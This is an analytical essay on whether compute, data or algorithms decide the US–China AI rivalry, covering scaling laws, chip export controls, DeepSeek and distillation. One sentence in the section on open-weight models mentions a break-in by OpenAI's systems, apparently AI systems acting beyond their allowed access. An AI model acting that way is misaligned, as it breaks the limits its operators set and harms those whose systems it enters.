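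The paper that helped convince Buchanan had therefore underestimated the importance of data. Compute and data are complements, so neither can replace the other for long. In the 2022 formula, with a fixed amount of text, even an infinitely large model can't get its loss below E + B / D^β. Kaplan and colleagues had seen a version of this problem in their own results. Because the amount of text was growing too slowly, their formulas for compute and data began to contradict each other at less than three times GPT-3's compute, though they warned that this estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way.

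This does little to support Lee's argument, because language models learn mostly from public text. The main source is Common Crawl, an open collection of more than 250 billion web pages, which developers in Beijing and San Francisco can both download. A billion people's shopping and payment records can't replace it. Data has become more important to frontier models than Buchanan thought in 2020, but the supply of the data they need doesn't depend on how many app users a country has. His conclusion about China's data still holds for these models, though not for the reason the 2020 scaling laws seemed to give.

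### When the text runs out

Public text is limited, however, and if developers run out of it, private data could again set countries apart. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the most detailed estimate of when public text will run out in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which they revised in 2024. They estimate that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They think only 10 to 40 percent of this text is good enough for training once duplicates are removed. Developers can train on the good text several times, though with diminishing returns, which brings the effective stock to about 400 trillion tokens.

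The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, developers will use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028, or slightly earlier if they train small models for longer. At the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, the stock would support a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 100 times the largest known run, which Epoch AI identifies as Grok 4. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year, they would reach that size in just under three years.

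A possible reply is that developers can use compute to produce data. AlphaGo Zero, the last system in OpenAI's 300,000-fold comparison, learned by playing against itself, as did its more general successor AlphaZero, which had no records of human games, according to Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018). As such a program gets stronger, its games become better training data. Every round uses more compute but no new human data. Sutton valued self-play as a way to turn huge amounts of computation into learning.

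Developers use a similar method for language models. A model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program checks the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the successful approaches more likely. Developers can also train a model on synthetic data written by another model, such as worked solutions or rewritten articles. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the best models have improved by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. Reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning, but they also use more computing power for each answer, so the index doesn't show how much the extra training data contributed.

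The reply is weakest where answers are hard to check. The rules of Go determine who won, and a test can show whether code runs, but no program can reliably grade a legal strategy or a history of the Song dynasty. Without a good check, a model trained on its own writing can learn its own mistakes. Its writing also can't supply facts that are missing from both its training text and its simulator, such as how a new drug affects patients. Language models also need human text to begin with, while AlphaZero could start from the rules alone. Villalobos and colleagues say only that synthetic data, learning from other fields and more efficient use of data "might" support further progress.

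Buchanan's case is stronger where computing power can produce good data, because the country with more chips can then also make more data. Collected data keeps its value in areas where good data can't be produced this way, which likely include medical records and robots' experience of handling cloth. China's dataset programme and robot-training centres are aimed at this kind of data.

### Chips and national borders

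People can send a dataset or a published algorithm abroad at almost no cost, and many can use copies of it at once, whereas chips have to be manufactured and shipped. Buchanan's geopolitical argument depends on this difference and on how few countries can make the best chips.

In 2020, American companies dominated the market for chip-design software. The leading chip factories were in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, and companies from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States held more than 90 percent of the market for chip-making equipment. For new competitors, a factory cost more than $20 billion, some of its machines cost more than $100 million each, and the price of a factory was doubling about every four years.

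China had been trying to catch up in chipmaking since 1977, when its planners expected to be internationally competitive within several years. It launched a large state investment fund in 2014 and planned to meet 80 percent of its own demand for chips by 2030. But Buchanan reported that it still imported 84 percent of its chips, and that foreign companies made half of those produced in China. Chinese companies therefore made only about 8 percent of the country's supply, and their factories relied mostly on Western designs, software and equipment.

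Buchanan called this a structural advantage for "the United States and its allies", and it depends on the allies. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) reports that American factories' share of world chip production fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2021. The largest manufacturer is in Taiwan, and the review cites China's intentions toward the island as a reason the supply chain will stay fragile. The United States can therefore restrict China's access to compute only with other governments' help, and a war over Taiwan could cut off its own supply too.

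The essay recommended more spending on research and affordable compute for academics, few if any of whom could have paid to train GPT-3. It also proposed export controls, two years before the Biden administration imposed them while Buchanan was working in the White House. The Trump administration had already pressed the Dutch government in 2018 to block the sale of a $150 million chip-making machine to China.

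Buchanan warned that controls could have diminishing returns and might even help China's chip industry in the long run by protecting it from Western competition. He therefore thought limits on chip-making equipment were the most promising option, because China was less likely to be able to develop that equipment itself. A ban on chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers who can no longer buy from abroad, while a ban on equipment makes it harder to supply them.

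## Has the argument for computing power held up since 2022?

In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed export controls much like those Buchanan had proposed two years earlier. They covered advanced computing chips, chip-making equipment and exports meant for Chinese supercomputers, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a later update from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Exporters needed a licence from the bureau, which would normally refuse one for the most capable chips.

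### From essay to export controls

Buchanan was one of a small group of White House officials who had pushed for the controls since 2021. In his ChinaTalk interview, recorded in late 2025, he recalls that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, listened to them when most of the government was busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. To justify the controls, the officials cited nuclear weapons and code-breaking first, then very powerful AI. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the rules.

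The 2022 rule had a large gap because it restricted a chip only if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, slowed the connections on its best chip and sold that version to China as the H800. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance per unit of chip area. In December 2024 it extended the controls to more chip-making equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to an AI chip.

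The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened these rules. In May 2025 it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more capable chip than the H800, by having the bureau judge each application on its merits. Exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders, and total shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of its American sales. Buchanan opposed the change. He told the podcast Practical AI that, under China's own plans, its companies would not make a chip as powerful until 2028.

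Few H200s reached China at first, partly because Beijing also required import licences. China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips after selling $2.4 billion worth in a quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Buchanan warned in 2020 that export controls might protect Chinese chipmakers from Western competition, but by 2026 Beijing was limiting that competition itself.

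The latest American rule deals with rented chips. Exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad since November 2023, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. But a Chinese company could still rent chips that a Malaysian company owned. The new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires exporters to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. It also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

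"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already exceed it have until February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers, so nobody can yet measure the rule's effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two presidents met on the day the rule took effect and left their disputes over AI chips unresolved.

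### What Buchanan would change

Buchanan thinks events have confirmed his argument. He told ChinaTalk that the scaling laws had held for five years, and that ideas he could not prove to anyone in 2021 had come true. He has softened his position on data, though. On Practical AI he said that performance "does scale with data" but that computing power tends to be the limiting factor. This fits the 2022 scaling results better than his 2020 slogan did.

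Most of Buchanan's regrets are about timing. He would have restricted high-bandwidth memory earlier and used the 2023 chip measure from the start, which would have covered the H800. He also thinks the administration could have banned chip-making equipment outright by claiming authority over foreign machines that depend on American technology. It negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments instead. According to Jordan Schneider, his interviewer, exports of equipment to China doubled after the controls began, and the rules could stop one factory from buying it while leaving another across the street free to do so. This is a serious failing by Buchanan's own standards, because his 2020 essay called equipment the most promising thing to control.

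He also considers whether the American government might be unable to enforce its rules, an objection he says he never heard from the policy's opponents. He rejects the objection, but agrees that the bureau has far too little money for enforcement.

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a lead in compute only "buys us time" and that a country gets no credit for a lead it fails to use. He divides the rivalry with China into three contests: building the best models, spreading them around the world, and putting them to work in national security. Compute helps most with the first. He compares AI in the third contest to the tank, which Britain and France had in the First World War but Germany used more effectively at the start of the Second. He told Practical AI that a large lead would also give democracies time to work on safety, because they would feel less pressure to race.

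Energy could reduce the American advantage in computing power. Buchanan says China is "crushing" the United States in energy production, and China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Abundant electricity lets a country run more chips, including less efficient ones, while American companies may own chips they cannot power.

Buchanan has a stake in this debate. He advises AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic, which has campaigned for strict chip controls. But he published his argument in 2020, before Anthropic existed.

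### DeepSeek's challenge

The most famous evidence against Buchanan's argument came from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. R1 did about as well on mathematics and coding tests as o1, then OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million. Many investors concluded that good AI needed far fewer chips than they had thought, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day.

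V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which greatly reduces the compute needed for training. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter for each token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly ten times the compute used for GPT-3. Meta had used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 12 times as many, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, and V3 beat that model on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. This is strong evidence that good engineering can make up for a large shortage of compute, at least for a while.

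DeepSeek's low-cost model is much weaker evidence that compute doesn't matter. The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for about two months, so the model still depended on American chips, which had reached China through the gap in the first rule. The new rental limit wouldn't prevent a project of this size. If a Chinese company were a data centre's only Chinese customer, it could rent just under 760 H200s and repeat the run in about five months.

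Buchanan told Practical AI that DeepSeek's engineers are very talented and that he would have liked them all to move to the United States. This fits Imbrie's 2024 remark that people underlie all three parts of the triad. But Buchanan denied that DeepSeek disproves his argument, saying the company trained on "smuggled or stockpiled American chips" and still lagged behind American companies. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money. In a December 2025 paper on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to having less training compute than the leading closed models.

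Other Chinese developers have made the same complaint. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 percent or less. Such statements are useful evidence because Chinese companies have little to gain from sounding weak to customers and investors, although they might hope for more state support or looser controls.

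Lee interprets the record differently. In March 2025 he told Reuters that China was about three months behind in some core technologies, and called the American controls a "double-edged sword" that had pushed Chinese companies to work more efficiently. In 2026 he put the gap at about six months and said the controls had failed. The two estimates may not measure the same thing, but they don't show the gap closing.

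Lee also has a stake, as head of the Chinese AI company 01.AI. It stopped training the largest models in early 2025 because of the cost and turned to business products built largely on DeepSeek's work, so he benefits if customers trust Chinese open-weight models. The change also shows how hard it is for a smaller developer to afford frontier training.

### A large gap in chips and a small gap in models

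Independent estimates show a much larger difference in computing power than in the quality of the best models. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters found about 75 percent of their total performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. The survey covered only some 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, so these shares are uncertain. In the July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, Schneider cited his organisation's own estimate that the rest of the world had 10 or 12 times as much computing power as China, counting both chips and access to cloud computing.

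Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier on its index of general ability by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Schneider estimated that the gap had shrunk from 18 months after ChatGPT to nine, grown again to 12, and fallen to five or six by July 2026. Lee's figure of six months is therefore close to both estimates, but people disagree about what a gap of that size implies about the controls.

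The controls failed if they were meant to stop China from building strong models. If the aim was to preserve as large a lead as possible, judging them requires knowing how far behind China would be without them, which nobody can observe. Leaks make their effect even harder to judge. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be around a million chips. If the estimate is even roughly right, it supports Lee's view that the controls leak, and it makes China's best models a poor guide to what its companies could do without American hardware.

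Schneider thinks the compute ratio matters more over ten years than the gap between the best models. Running a model for millions of customers takes far more computing power than training it, so a Chinese company without enough chips could have an excellent model and still be unable to offer it widely.

Open-weight models partly avoid this problem, because other companies can run them on their own chips. An American cloud provider can serve Kimi K3, a strong model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, so its spread isn't limited by China's computing power. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, used a Chinese model that month to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's systems. China can therefore compete well in Buchanan's second contest, worldwide adoption, even while it is behind in chips. Low prices per token can make these models look more appealing than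 they are, though. Sebastian Mallaby, the podcast's host, said that Kimi K3 was cheap per token but not per completed task.

### What better algorithms change

Algorithms have improved so quickly that neither the number of chips nor the number of data records explains much on its own. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with roughly 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate.

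A rough calculation shows how a large gap in chips can produce a small gap in time. Suppose China has one-eleventh of the computing power, and the amount needed for any given result falls 13-fold a year for everyone. China then reaches today's American level in log 11 / log 13 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months, and sooner if it also adds chips. The calculation is only an illustration, because Epoch AI measured the cost of using models, which also reflects cheaper hardware. But it shows how Schneider's ratio and Lee's six months can both be correct, since compute determines who reaches a new level first and better algorithms let others follow soon afterwards.

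Falling costs weaken Buchanan's case in one respect, because controls can't keep a capability out of China for long once it exists. They also weaken Lee's case, because he assumed in 2018 that the main discoveries were over, but algorithms have kept changing quickly.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), by the evaluation group METR, reports an even sharper change. OpenAI had published figures on how well its base models, before any later training, predict unseen text, here the company's own code. METR used them to calculate that loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction takes many times more compute than the one before.

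More chips can't explain this change. In the 2020 formula, L = (C₀ / C)^0.050, fivefold growth in compute lowers loss by about 8 percent a year. For compute alone to make loss fall seven times as fast, it would have to grow 5⁷-fold, or about 78,000-fold, each year. A better algorithm lowers the constant C₀, so the same compute gives a lower loss. Halving C₀ reduces loss as much as doubling the number of chips. Better training data could also lower loss for the same compute, particularly if the data resembled OpenAI's code more closely. METR's figures also come from only one company.

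The scaling laws have therefore held in that more compute still gives better models when the method stays the same, but they don't predict progress when the method is improving quickly. Faster progress also makes each month of lag matter more. If models improve more in six months than they used to in a year, a country six months behind in 2026 may be further behind in ability than one that was a year behind in 2024.

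Whether better algorithms help China depends on how fast they spread. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, while the leading American companies keep most of theirs secret. OpenAI expects that AI systems could themselves produce a surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If so, companies with more chips could run more of these systems, and their lead in compute would also give them a lead in algorithms.

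### Did user data decide anything?

User data explains little of either country's position in frontier models. DeepSeek, which had no popular consumer product before January 2025, produced the Chinese model that alarmed American investors. If Lee's 2018 argument applied to language models, that model should have come from Tencent, which runs WeChat and had one of the world's richest records of daily life. OpenAI and Anthropic also reached the frontier without a social network, online shop or payment service, and Google, which had far more user data than either, had to catch up with ChatGPT.

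Schneider recalls people arguing as early as 2021 that data and algorithms would roughly cancel out between the United States and China, so computing power would decide the long-term result. He points out that Chinese companies can pay experts to write training examples, just as American ones do. Conversations with chatbots and coding assistants may now help developers improve their products, but companies seldom publish enough information to measure the benefit.

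Some of the most valuable data for Chinese developers may have come from their American rivals. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Trump administration has also accused China of reverse engineering American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours chip controls, so it has reasons to publicise such cases. If its account is accurate, the Chinese developers wanted data that American models had generated using American computing power, and records of Chinese shopping and payments could not have replaced that data.
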